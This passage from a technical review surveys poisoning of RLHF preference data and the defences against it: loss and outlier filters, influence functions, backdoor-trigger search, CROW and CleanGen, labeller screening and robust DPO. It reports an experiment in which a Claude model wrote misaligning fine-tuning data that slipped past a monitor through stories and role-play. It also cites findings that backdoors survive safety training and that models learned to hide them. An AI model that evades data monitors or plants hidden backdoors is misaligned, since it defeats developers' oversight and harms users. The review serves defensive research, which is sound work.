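A loss filter removes labels that contradict what the model learned from the other data. Honest minority labels contradict it as much as false labels do, so the filter can remove both. In the example of 100 labellers, ten flips left 80 labels for A and 20 for B. Each label for B then has a loss of ln 5, about 1.6, whether it is honest or false, and a filter that removes all 20 discards ten honest opinions. If the attacker wins a majority for B, the filter removes honest labels for A instead, as TRIM did. Loss filters also failed against Wu and colleagues' label flips and against the planted refusals in *Poison Once,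 Refuse Forever*.

Entropy measures how evenly the model splits probability between the two answers. Swapping the label doesn't change the entropy, which probably explains why it did even worse than loss.

### Outliers among embeddings

An outlier test ignores the loss and looks for pairs whose internal representations are unusual. Let a be the reward model's activity on the preferred answer followed by its activity on the rejected one, and let μ and Σ be the average and covariance of a over a set of trusted pairs. The Mahalanobis distance is

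distance = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a pair lies from the average of the trusted pairs, giving more weight to deviations in directions where trusted pairs vary little. A nearest-neighbour alternative measures the distance to the k-th closest trusted pair, so it doesn't assume that trusted pairs form a single cluster.

Both tests performed close to chance, even though Min and colleagues chose the network layer and the value of k that gave the best AUC. A developer couldn't make that choice without already knowing which labels were false. The tests rely on poisoned records looking different, but a label flip only swaps the order of the two answers and leaves their text unchanged. Injected pairs should be easier to find this way if they contain an odd trigger, or if a language model wrote their answers and the rest of the dataset is human posts.

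### Disagreement among reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models on different parts of the data and flag the pairs whose reward gaps vary widely between models. Min and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, but a small calculation shows what its success depends on.

Suppose a developer splits 40,000 preference pairs into five equal parts, trains a reward model on each, and scores every pair with the four models that weren't trained on it. If an attacker flipped 2,000 labels and they are spread randomly across the parts, each part contains about 400 of them, still 5% of its 8,000 pairs. All five models then learn much the same false preference, so their scores agree. If instead a single dishonest contractor supplied 1,000 labels and the developer keeps each contractor's work in one part, four of the models are trained without those labels, and the fifth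 model's scores differ from theirs.

Models can also disagree about pairs that aren't poisoned. Models trained on a fifth of the data will differ most where the data are thin, so many of the flagged pairs are likely to be unpoisoned ones about small groups or rare subjects. And when every label is honest, as in Hahm and colleagues' attack, the poisoned pairs may not cause any disagreement.

### Review by a language model

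A developer can ask a language model to choose the better answer in each pair, then flag the pairs where its choice differs from the label. Min and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving each model three worked examples. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence function caught 5.3% more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. On flattery, its lead was 14.8% over GPT-4o and 11.9% over Gemini. Giving the models up to 50 examples did not help.

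Current models would probably judge individual answers better than these two did. But a reviewer who sees one pair at a time can only detect problems visible in that pair. RankPoison, for instance, flips labels in favour of longer answers that are about as safe as the alternative, and each of those labels is defensible on its own.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers asked a Claude model for fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. The monitor was much like the ones Anthropic runs on its own training data, and Claude could practise against it. After enough attempts, Claude got such data through, usually by embedding the bad behaviour in stories or role-play.

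Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset had up to 5,000 examples, and that the experiment rejected a dataset if the monitor flagged more than 10% of its rows or more than 100 rows. In the most common method, the assistant did what the user asked in each example, so no single row looked wrong, and the harmful pattern emerged only across thousands of rows.

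The game favoured the attacker, because a contractor or chat user wouldn't normally have a copy of the monitor, and Claude's data didn't have to resemble real training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also describe the monitor as only one of several defences. Still, the result suggests that a dataset can be unsafe even when a capable reviewer has approved every record in it. The data were examples for a model to imitate, so the result doesn't show that the same is possible with preference pairs.

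Anthropic reported that a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls, though only when the two shared a base model. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes an attack that plants a chosen bias through text meant to look harmless to human inspectors and automated filters.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what a record does to the trained model, whatever the record looks like. The developer supplies a small set of trusted pairs and asks how the reward model's loss on them would change if one training record counted for slightly more:

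influence = −(gradient of trusted loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the record's loss)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive influence means that giving the record more weight would make the model worse on the trusted pairs.

As an example of the formula, suppose a reward model has two features, quality and length. Let v again be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and suppose the trusted pairs favour better and shorter answers, with v = (0.5, −1). At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If we take H to be the identity matrix, the influence of a record is −0.25 times the dot product of its v with the trusted v.

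| Training record | v | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: better answer, slightly longer | (1, 0.2) | −0.075 |
| Honest: better answer, much longer | (0.4, 1) | +0.200 |
| Flipped: worse answer, much longer | (−0.2, 1) | +0.275 |

The flipped label has the most harmful score, but an honest vote for a good long answer comes close. Any threshold low enough to catch weaker flips would also flag that vote.

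The full calculation is impractical for a language model because H has a row and a column for every trained parameter. Min and colleagues trained only an adapter, used an existing approximation for H⁻¹ and compressed each record's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds. A developer who keeps the compressed gradients can therefore check for a different bias quickly by supplying new trusted pairs.

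Choosing the trusted pairs is the hard part. To find the length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one. A general validation set worked less well. As few as 50 pairs were enough for accurate detection, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. The developer therefore needs to suspect a particular bias and have clean examples that contradict it. To find labels that harm one demographic group, the developer would presumably need trusted pairs about that group.

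The detector also found labeling errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers checked the 100 pairs it ranked most suspicious in the original HH-RLHF data. They judged 47 of the labels wrong and 38 correct, and considered the other 15 pairs ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, they judged 13 labels wrong.

Min and colleagues next tried to repair the length-biased dataset by flipping the most suspicious 6.56% of labels. The reward model's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer rose from 49.9% to 59.4%, slightly above the 58.5% of a model trained on clean labels. On pairs where people preferred the longer answer, it fell from 44.9% to 40.8%. Weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, even the clean model's accuracy was only 49%, no better than guessing. The repair clearly reduced the bias toward longer answers, but the reward model is too weak to show whether the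 repair also restored its ability to identify better answers.

A more recent method works at a much larger scale. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped the Hessian and compared gradients directly, using only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They tested the method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, scoring 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples by how closely their gradients matched those of the harmful answers. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

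Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of the fine-tuning dataset that most resembled unsafe answers. An automated jailbreak attack succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the rest, and the filter outperformed review by a language model. This dataset also consisted of examples to imitate, but the approach could still be useful for preference data once a tester has noticed a fault. The filter could then look for data resembling the assistant's own bad answers, such as refusals to one group. This would only help trace the source of harms that testers already know about.

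### Rare poison and false alarms

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because honest pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones. If q is the poisoning rate, t the share of poisoned pairs that the detector catches and f the share of honest pairs that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are poisoned = t · q / [t · q + f · (1 − q)]

The table applies this to 40,000 pairs and a detector that catches 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. This detector is far better than any in Min and colleagues' comparison.

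| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs flagged | Honest pairs flagged | Share of flags that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 | 1,998 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 180 | 1,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 360 | 1,980 | 15% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 1,900 | 49% |

If 1% of pairs were poisoned, half the flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about 0.9% of honest pairs. The influence function wrongly flagged a much larger share. When it is set to catch 80% of the length flips, 14% of its flags would be correct if 6.56% of labels were false, as in the experiment, and about 2% would be correct if only 1% were false.

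Ordinary labeling mistakes make poisoned comparisons even harder to find. If 13% of honest labels are wrong, as in the random sample from HH-RLHF, and 1% of comparisons are poisoned, then even a perfect detector of wrong labels would find about 13 honest mistakes for every poisoned label. The developer could use the detector to improve the dataset, but not to determine whether anyone had attacked it.

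A second, independent detector with the same error rates would help a lot. Of the 2,340 pairs flagged at the 1% rate, it would flag 324 poisoned and 99 honest ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two detectors that both flag unusual opinions are not independent and would make many of the same mistakes. Evidence about who supplied a label is more likely to add new information.

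A developer who deletes every flagged pair doesn't need most flags to be correct. At the 1% rate, deletion removes 360 of the 400 poisoned pairs and 5% of the honest ones. Losing that much honest data does little harm if the losses are spread evenly, but most of them may fall on pairs about a small group. In the earlier example of 2,000 pairs about one group, 400 flips left 1,200 labels for the fair answer and 800 for the unfair one, of which 400 were honest. A detector that sees only the texts and labels can't tell those 400 from the flipped ones, so deleting all the flipped pairs means deleting the 400 honest ones too.

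### Searching a finished model for its trigger

If poisoned comparisons go undetected, the developer may still be able to find the backdoor in the trained assistant. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The organisers had tuned each model by reinforcement learning on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with a poisoning rate of 25% and a different trigger for each model. For each model, contestants had to find a short string that made it answer harmful requests when added to the end of any prompt.

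A clean reward model scored the answers, and the total was the sum of the five models' average rewards. Lower totals mean more harmful answers. The planted triggers lowered the total, and the last column shows how much of that drop each team reproduced.

| Strings added to the prompts | Total reward | Share of the planted effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
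| First-placed team | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second-placed team | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third-placed team | −20.4 | 65% |

The two best teams compared the models' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model stores for each token. They reasoned that a trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should change more during training than in a model with a different trigger. For four of the five models, the winners cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. That reduces the number of five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to fewer than a billion, few enough for a random search guided by the reward model.

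This shortcut is seldom available outside a contest because it requires several models that share a starting point but were poisoned differently. The third-placed team evolved strings that made harmful answers more probable, without comparing models, but found no effective string for one of the five models.

The contestants also knew much more than a developer would. They knew that every model had a backdoor, that its trigger made the model give harmful answers, and that the trigger came at the end of the prompt. They also knew the trigger's approximate length, and late in the contest the organisers added hints about the triggers' form. The backdoors were strong because the poisoning rate was 25%, five times the lowest rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived reinforcement learning.

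Only 12 teams submitted valid entries, and about five of those made almost no progress. On one model, the winners' string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, even though the two had no tokens in common. A successful search therefore doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model, because optimised strings can also break the safety training of clean models. A developer would have to run the same search on a clean model for comparison.

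These methods would not easily find an attack aimed at one demographic group. The trigger might be the group's name or dialect, which contains no odd tokens, and the damage might be a polite refusal, which a harmlessness reward model would score as safe.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some later methods skip the search and try to suppress whatever backdoor a model may have. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two of them on a version of Llama 2 7B biased for or against abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Their attacker is the model's builder, who controls the whole training run, can poison from 5% to 100% of the data, and then offers the model to others. The experiments therefore test the methods under severe conditions and don't show what a dishonest labeller could achieve.

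Two of the attacks used DPO. In the simpler one, the preferred answer in each pair was biased and the rejected answer was the model's normal one. In the other, the preferred answer was the normal answer with the biased one added to the end, so both answers in a pair began with the same text. Das and colleagues also trained models to imitate biased answers, including with Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), an existing attack in which a stronger model writes the examples.

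CROW, the first removal method, relies on the observation that a model's internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs than on triggered ones. It trains the suspect model further to make those changes smooth. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a clean reference model beside it. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the token the reference model predicts.

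The table shows results for the attempts to plant negative views without the added normal answer, averaged over three topics and four poisoning rates. GPT-5-nano rated negativity from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the clean model scored 0.46, and guessing gives 0.25.

| | DPO | Imitation | VPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity after the attack | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
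| Negativity after CROW | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Negativity after CleanGen | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| MMLU after the attack | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| MMLU after CROW | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| MMLU after CleanGen | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

CROW removed most of the bias that DPO had introduced, but the resulting model did only slightly better than guessing on MMLU. CROW had no effect on VPI, the strongest attack. CleanGen returned every model to about its original tone and kept its knowledge intact, but it requires holding two models in memory whenever the assistant runs.

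The DPO attack's average score overstates how well it worked. Its highest negativity score, 0.61 for Biden at a poisoning rate of 5%, came from a model whose MMLU score had dropped to 0.21, so any developer who ran a routine benchmark would have rejected it. Adding the normal answer to the preferred side kept MMLU at about 0.43 on average, with slightly less bias (0.26).

None of the attacks produced much positive bias, probably because the clean model already favoured all three topics. DPO without the added answer made the model slightly more negative, at 0.15, and CROW then raised that figure to 0.19. Running a removal method as a precaution can therefore introduce bias.

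CleanGen's success depends on the reference model, which in these tests was the same Llama model before the attack. A company that tunes its own assistant could use the version from before preference tuning. But tuning on unpoisoned comparisons also raises the probability of some tokens, such as those that begin a refusal of a dangerous request, and CleanGen might undo part of that. If the attacker had also poisoned the imitation data, the reference model could contain the same backdoor.

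Ordinary safety training can't reliably replace these methods. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* reports an experiment in which planted backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO on clean pairs deactivated a backdoor planted through imitation. Whether further training removes a backdoor evidently depends on how the attacker planted it, which a developer who has only the finished model may not know.

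## Screening contractors and users

A developer who knows who supplied each label can pool each person's labels and find patterns that no single label shows. Suppose honest labellers choose the longer of two answers half the time, and a dishonest contractor chooses it 60% of the time. Over 1,000 labels, chance would rarely move an honest labeller's share by more than about 3 percentage points, so the contractor's 60% stands out. The same bias would not stand out in a user who compares only ten pairs, because chance can then move the share by 30 points.

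Labelling projects can attract a lot of careless work. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the team behind the Community Alignment preference dataset removed more than 350 labellers who had failed several checks. Some had pasted the same feedback repeatedly, and the team suspected others of using an AI tool to write it. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets whose organisers had classed 15% and 19% of participants as spammers. These people were probably trying to save time rather than to steer an assistant.

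### Limits on accounts

A company can check its contractors' identities and limit how many labels each one supplies. The operators of an open website know much less about their users. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. Reward models are trained with the same formula, but Chatbot Arena fits one score per model instead of one per answer.

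Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks on a record of 1.7 million real votes. An attacker who votes only when a favoured model appears can use about 1% of the contests. Earlier research found that gaining one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes, so a daily limit on votes per internet address would be a serious obstacle. A more efficient attacker trains a classifier to recognise every model from its writing and votes in every contest, since changing any rival's score can change the favoured model's rank. With 20,000 votes, this attack gained about ten places, compared with four for the simpler one.

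The researchers then tested three defences.

| Defence | Measured effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend accounts that cast the same vote 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstains whenever the favoured model is absent | The attacker can vote at random in those contests |
| Test whether an account's votes differ from normal voting | Detected random voting and one version of the efficient attack | With about 20% normal votes mixed in, detection accuracy fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain |
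| Discard votes against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time | Cut the efficient attack's gain from about ten places to six | Also discards honest votes for the weaker model |

The second version of the efficient attack, which relied only on the published scores, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in. Opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker evade a filter that discards unlikely votes. But like a high-loss filter, this one also discards honest minority votes, including all those for a model that really wins 25% of its contests against a stronger one.

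Min, Pang and colleagues attacked a ranking, which requires influencing many contests. An attacker who wants to plant one false claim through user ratings, as in *LLM Hypnosis*, can vote normally on everything else, so they would probably be harder to detect.

### Questions with known answers

A company can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, often called golden questions, and remove labellers who get too many wrong. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most certain and having experts check them. In an experiment with 90 labellers, these questions separated good labellers from poor ones better than instructed questions, which tell the labeller which option to choose. An instruction is easy to spot, so a careless labeller can follow it and still rush through the other questions.

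Labellers for Community Alignment had to complete a training phase before the main work, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. A saboteur could answer honestly during training and start lying afterwards, so a company also needs hidden tests during the main work.

Even hidden tests work only if they cover the subject of the attack. Suppose a contractor falsifies 10% of 1,000 labels, and the company has hidden 50 golden questions, whose correct answers it already knows, among them. If the contractor falsifies labels at random, the chance of getting every golden question right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if they falsify only labels about one demographic group, and none of the golden questions concern that group, they get every one right. Choosing golden questions whose answers are certain makes this worse, because it favours clear cases and an attacker can do plenty of damage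 on close ones.

### Asking the same question twice

Another check is to have somebody label the same pair again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two versions, one in which an expert relabels some of a contractor's pairs and one in which the contractor unknowingly sees some pairs twice. They assume that the contractor judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random. Let p be the probability that a careful contractor prefers the first answer, pₑ the same probability for the expert, and δ the chance that even a careful contractor guesses when a pair comes up again. Then

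agreement with the expert = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

agreement with oneself = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If p and pₑ are both 0.7, a fully careful contractor agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. If δ is 0.1, the careful contractor repeats the same choice 95% of the time, and the guesser 50%. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues analysed, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per contractor to judge quality reliably, even under ideal assumptions. A company that can pay for that much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

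Repeating questions is a cheap way to check whether people answer consistently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that human feedback often doesn't reflect real preferences, estimates that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. It recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But honest people are often inconsistent. In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, when two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

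A self-consistency check can't expose a saboteur who follows a rule. A contractor who always prefers the answer that praises a certain company will label a repeated comparison the same way both times and look more careful than most honest colleagues. Liu and colleagues designed the check to catch tired or unmotivated people, and they say explicitly that they don't assume bad intentions.

### Paying for careful work

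The results of such checks can also determine pay. Liu and colleagues model a contractor who weighs money against effort and a company that sees only how many of n checked labels pass. Under a bonus contract, the contractor earns a fixed extra sum for passing a threshold. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the pass rate. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe η directly, and the loss shrinks in proportion to

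bonus contract: 1/√(I · n · ln n)

linear contract: 1/(I · n)

where I measures how much one check reveals about η. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under the linear contract but only to about 44% under the bonus contract. A bonus mainly motivates people near the threshold, because someone well above it gains almost nothing from extra care.

The value of I depends on the kind of check:

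I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

The value of c is 1 − δ for repeated pairs and the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½) for expert checks. In the example above, these values are 0.9 and 0.16, so at η = 0.9 one repeated pair provides about as much information as 90 expert checks.

Better pay should reduce the careless labelling that can hide an attack. But it gives a saboteur little reason to stop, because consistently false labels earn full pay. The model also leaves out contractors who care what the assistant says or who take money from someone else.

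### Estimating reliability from disagreement

When several people label the same pairs, a developer can estimate each labeler's reliability without knowing any correct answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference data in a method called reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). RGPO builds on a technique that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

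RGPO assumes that each pair has a true preference t, which can be for answer A, for answer B or a tie. For each labeller j, it keeps a table Cⱼ(t, k) of the probability that j gives label k when the truth is t. It then alternates between two calculations. The estimation step works out how likely each possible truth is for a pair, given everyone's labels:

P(t) = prior(t) · [product of Cⱼ(t, label from j) over the pair's labellers] / [the same expression summed over all three values of t]

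The next step updates the tables, treating those probabilities as partial counts:

Cⱼ(t, k) = [sum of P(t) over pairs to which j gave label k] / [sum of P(t) over all pairs that j labelled]

It also resets prior(t) to the average of P(t) over all pairs. Once the estimates converge, labeller j's reliability score is the average of Cⱼ(t, t) over the three values of t.

Weighting labellers by their reliability can give a different answer from a majority vote. Ignoring ties, suppose one labeller is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The reliable one chooses A and the others choose B. With equal priors, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so A has an 80% chance of being right although it lost the vote.

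RGPO also gives contested pairs less weight in DPO. It scales each pair's loss according to how evenly the reliability-weighted votes divide between A and B. At one plausible setting (λ = 1 in the formula), a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable labellers gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref (10,461 pairs from 227 labellers) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs). The table shows how often the tuned models beat a GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

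| Model and data | Before tuning | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Only the improvement in the top row is statistically significant. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2 corrected for answer length, RGPO added 1.1 to 3.0 points in these four cases, and three of the gains were significant. Most of the benefit came from the reliability estimates rather than the weighting. In the top row, removing the weighting lowered the Arena-Hard score to 45.4%, while removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, below the score for plain DPO.

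These experiments involved ordinary disagreement among labellers and no attackers. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so the researchers used each label's position in the record as a stand-in for identity. That position wouldn't help a developer trace a real person. In MultiPref, most of the lowest-scoring labellers had supplied too few labels for a stable estimate. A reliability model's estimates for new or occasional users would be unstable for the same reason.

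### Ratings from unvetted users

Golden questions and repeated pairs don't suit a chat product, where users choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. Attentive users should then choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless ones. If μ is the share of the time that a fully attentive user would choose it, then

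share of choices for the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where η is again the user's attentiveness. The method estimates how attentiveness is distributed over all users, then infers it for each one. At μ = 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a random clicker 50%. With 50 ratings, the standard error is about 7 points, so the two are usually distinguishable.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 ratings each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. Training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the tuned model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 points, from 58–67% to 64–73%, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, as the theory predicts.

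The simulation included careless users but no malicious ones. Suppose an attacker uses ten of 50 ratings to promote a false claim, favouring the stronger model in half of those, and rates the other 40 attentively. The attacker still favours the stronger model in about 69% of all ratings, well within the normal range. The filter could also misjudge honest users, since the main version assumes that μ is the same for everyone. If both models are equally poor in a user's language, even careful choices will split about evenly, and the user will look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails.

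### Labellers who lie to get their way

A labeller may lie to pull the assistant towards their real preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labellers report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods lack this property.

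One of their examples has two labellers and two features, here called detail and warmth. The first labeller values only detail and the second values only warmth. The assistant can adopt a balanced style with half a unit of each, or a dry style with three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labellers are honest, a method that maximises their average benefit picks the balanced style, and each labeller's benefit is ½. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out and the method picks the dry style. The first labeller's benefit rises to ¾ and the second's drops to zero.

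Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller among any number can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no one cares about. The proof does not measure how much harm a typical dishonest labeller would do.

Full protection can also greatly reduce a method's benefit. With k labellers, every strategyproof method will, on some problems, deliver at most 1/k of the average benefit that an ideal method could achieve, which is 2.5% for 40 contractors. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

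Their remedy settles for approximate protection. It fits a separate reward to each labeller, takes the median weight for each feature and picks the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. Suppose five labellers give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the last one reports 10 instead, the average jumps from 0.4 to 2.28, but the median stays at 0.4. With d features and n labels from each labeller, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

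gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of average benefit ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ and κ* are smaller when a labeller's pairs cover more of what an assistant might do.

The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Keeping the last term constant while doubling the number of labellers requires four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. A chat user with ten ratings could never supply enough for a separate reward. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant can combine features freely, for example by becoming warmer without losing detail, which real assistants often can't do. A median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 60 labellers give a feature no weight and 40 give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.4 but the median is zero.

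### Honest minorities and colluding liars

Fleisig and colleagues tested how often agreement checks remove honest dissenters. They used the two datasets with known spammers, one of safety judgements about harmful language and the other of crowd workers' opinions about their work. They ranked participants with a reliability model (MACE) and two measures of agreement, then removed those with the lowest scores.

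On the safety data, removing only the lowest 2–4% of labellers gave the best results, although 15% were spammers. On the opinion survey, no method classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest, and removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other people, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time.

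Raw agreement can favour spammers who give every answer the same label. Suppose 70% of honest labellers would call each of a set of borderline answers safe. Two honest labellers would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading would agree with honest labellers 70% of the time.

Colluding attackers benefit in the same way. For example, suppose five people each label the same 1,000 pairs, 100 of which concern one group. On the other 900, each person independently gives the right label 90% of the time. On the 100, three colluders always choose the unfair answer, while the two honest labellers choose the fair one 90% of the time. If a reliability model gets the 900 pairs right but accepts the majority's choice on the 100, it scores each colluder at 91% and each honest labeller at 82%. With those scores, even when both honest labellers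 choose the fair answer, the model assigns a 98% probability to the unfair answer being correct. A company that dismissed the two labellers with the lowest scores would dismiss the honest ones.

Colluding labelers need a majority only among the people who label the targeted pairs, which could mean two or three people for a language with few speakers.

Screening people for consistency with their own ratings avoids comparing them with a majority, but it can still remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues studied about 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They called a rater inconsistent if their ratings within one theme, such as privacy, varied a lot compared with their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. For 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half rated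 prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so a developer who kept only those people would train a stricter assistant.

This result doesn't show that the discarded ratings were wrong. In a simulation with panels of five, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The measure may also penalise someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

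Race, sex, age, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the study does not show that the filter would remove a demographic minority. The judgements lost were the more permissive ones, regardless of who made them. RGPO could cause a similar loss because it raised the share of pairs classed as ties from about 12% to about 30% and dropped them from training. Some of those pairs may have divided people because different groups want different things.

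A developer can rely more on evidence unrelated to opinion, such as failed attention checks, implausibly fast work or several accounts at one internet address. Such evidence can raise suspicion about colluders without counting against honest dissenters. The developer can also remove fewer people, or have someone review suspects' work before dismissing them.

Another response is to stop merging all labels into a single judgment. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how datasets handle disagreement, argues that majority voting silences minorities on subjective questions. It describes jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups make up a panel and sees how people from those groups would judge the same content. Comparing labellers with others from their own group would similarly protect honest minorities from an unsympathetic majority. But unless the company can verify group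 membership, this makes collusion easier, because a few attackers could claim to belong to a small group and become its majority.

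## Training methods that tolerate bad labels

Screening never catches every false label, so developers can also change the training method to limit the harm from those that remain. How well this works depends on what the method assumes about the errors, and most methods assume they are accidental rather than planted by an attacker.

### Correcting for random flips

The mildest assumption is that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, whatever the pair contains. Let m again be the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice. Plain DPO's loss on the record is L(m) = −log σ(m), and with the label swapped it would be L(−m). Two variants of DPO combine these terms:

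conservative DPO loss = (1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Mitchell proposed the conservative version in 2023, and Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan derived the robust version in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Suppose the model favours the truly better answer by a gap of 2 and the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.1.

| Loss | Label correct (m = 2) | Label flipped (m = −2) | Average with 10% flips |
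|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.33 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.33 | 1.93 | 0.49 |
| Robust DPO | −0.12 | 2.38 | 0.13 |

Robust DPO's loss averages 0.13, the same as plain DPO's loss on the correct label. The errors therefore cancel out over many records, although the loss on any one record can be negative.

In the example of 100 labellers, accidental flips at a rate of 10% change the honest split of 90 to 10 into 82 to 18. When a share q of the labels favours A, training with the robust loss has the same effect as training plain DPO on a share of

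(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

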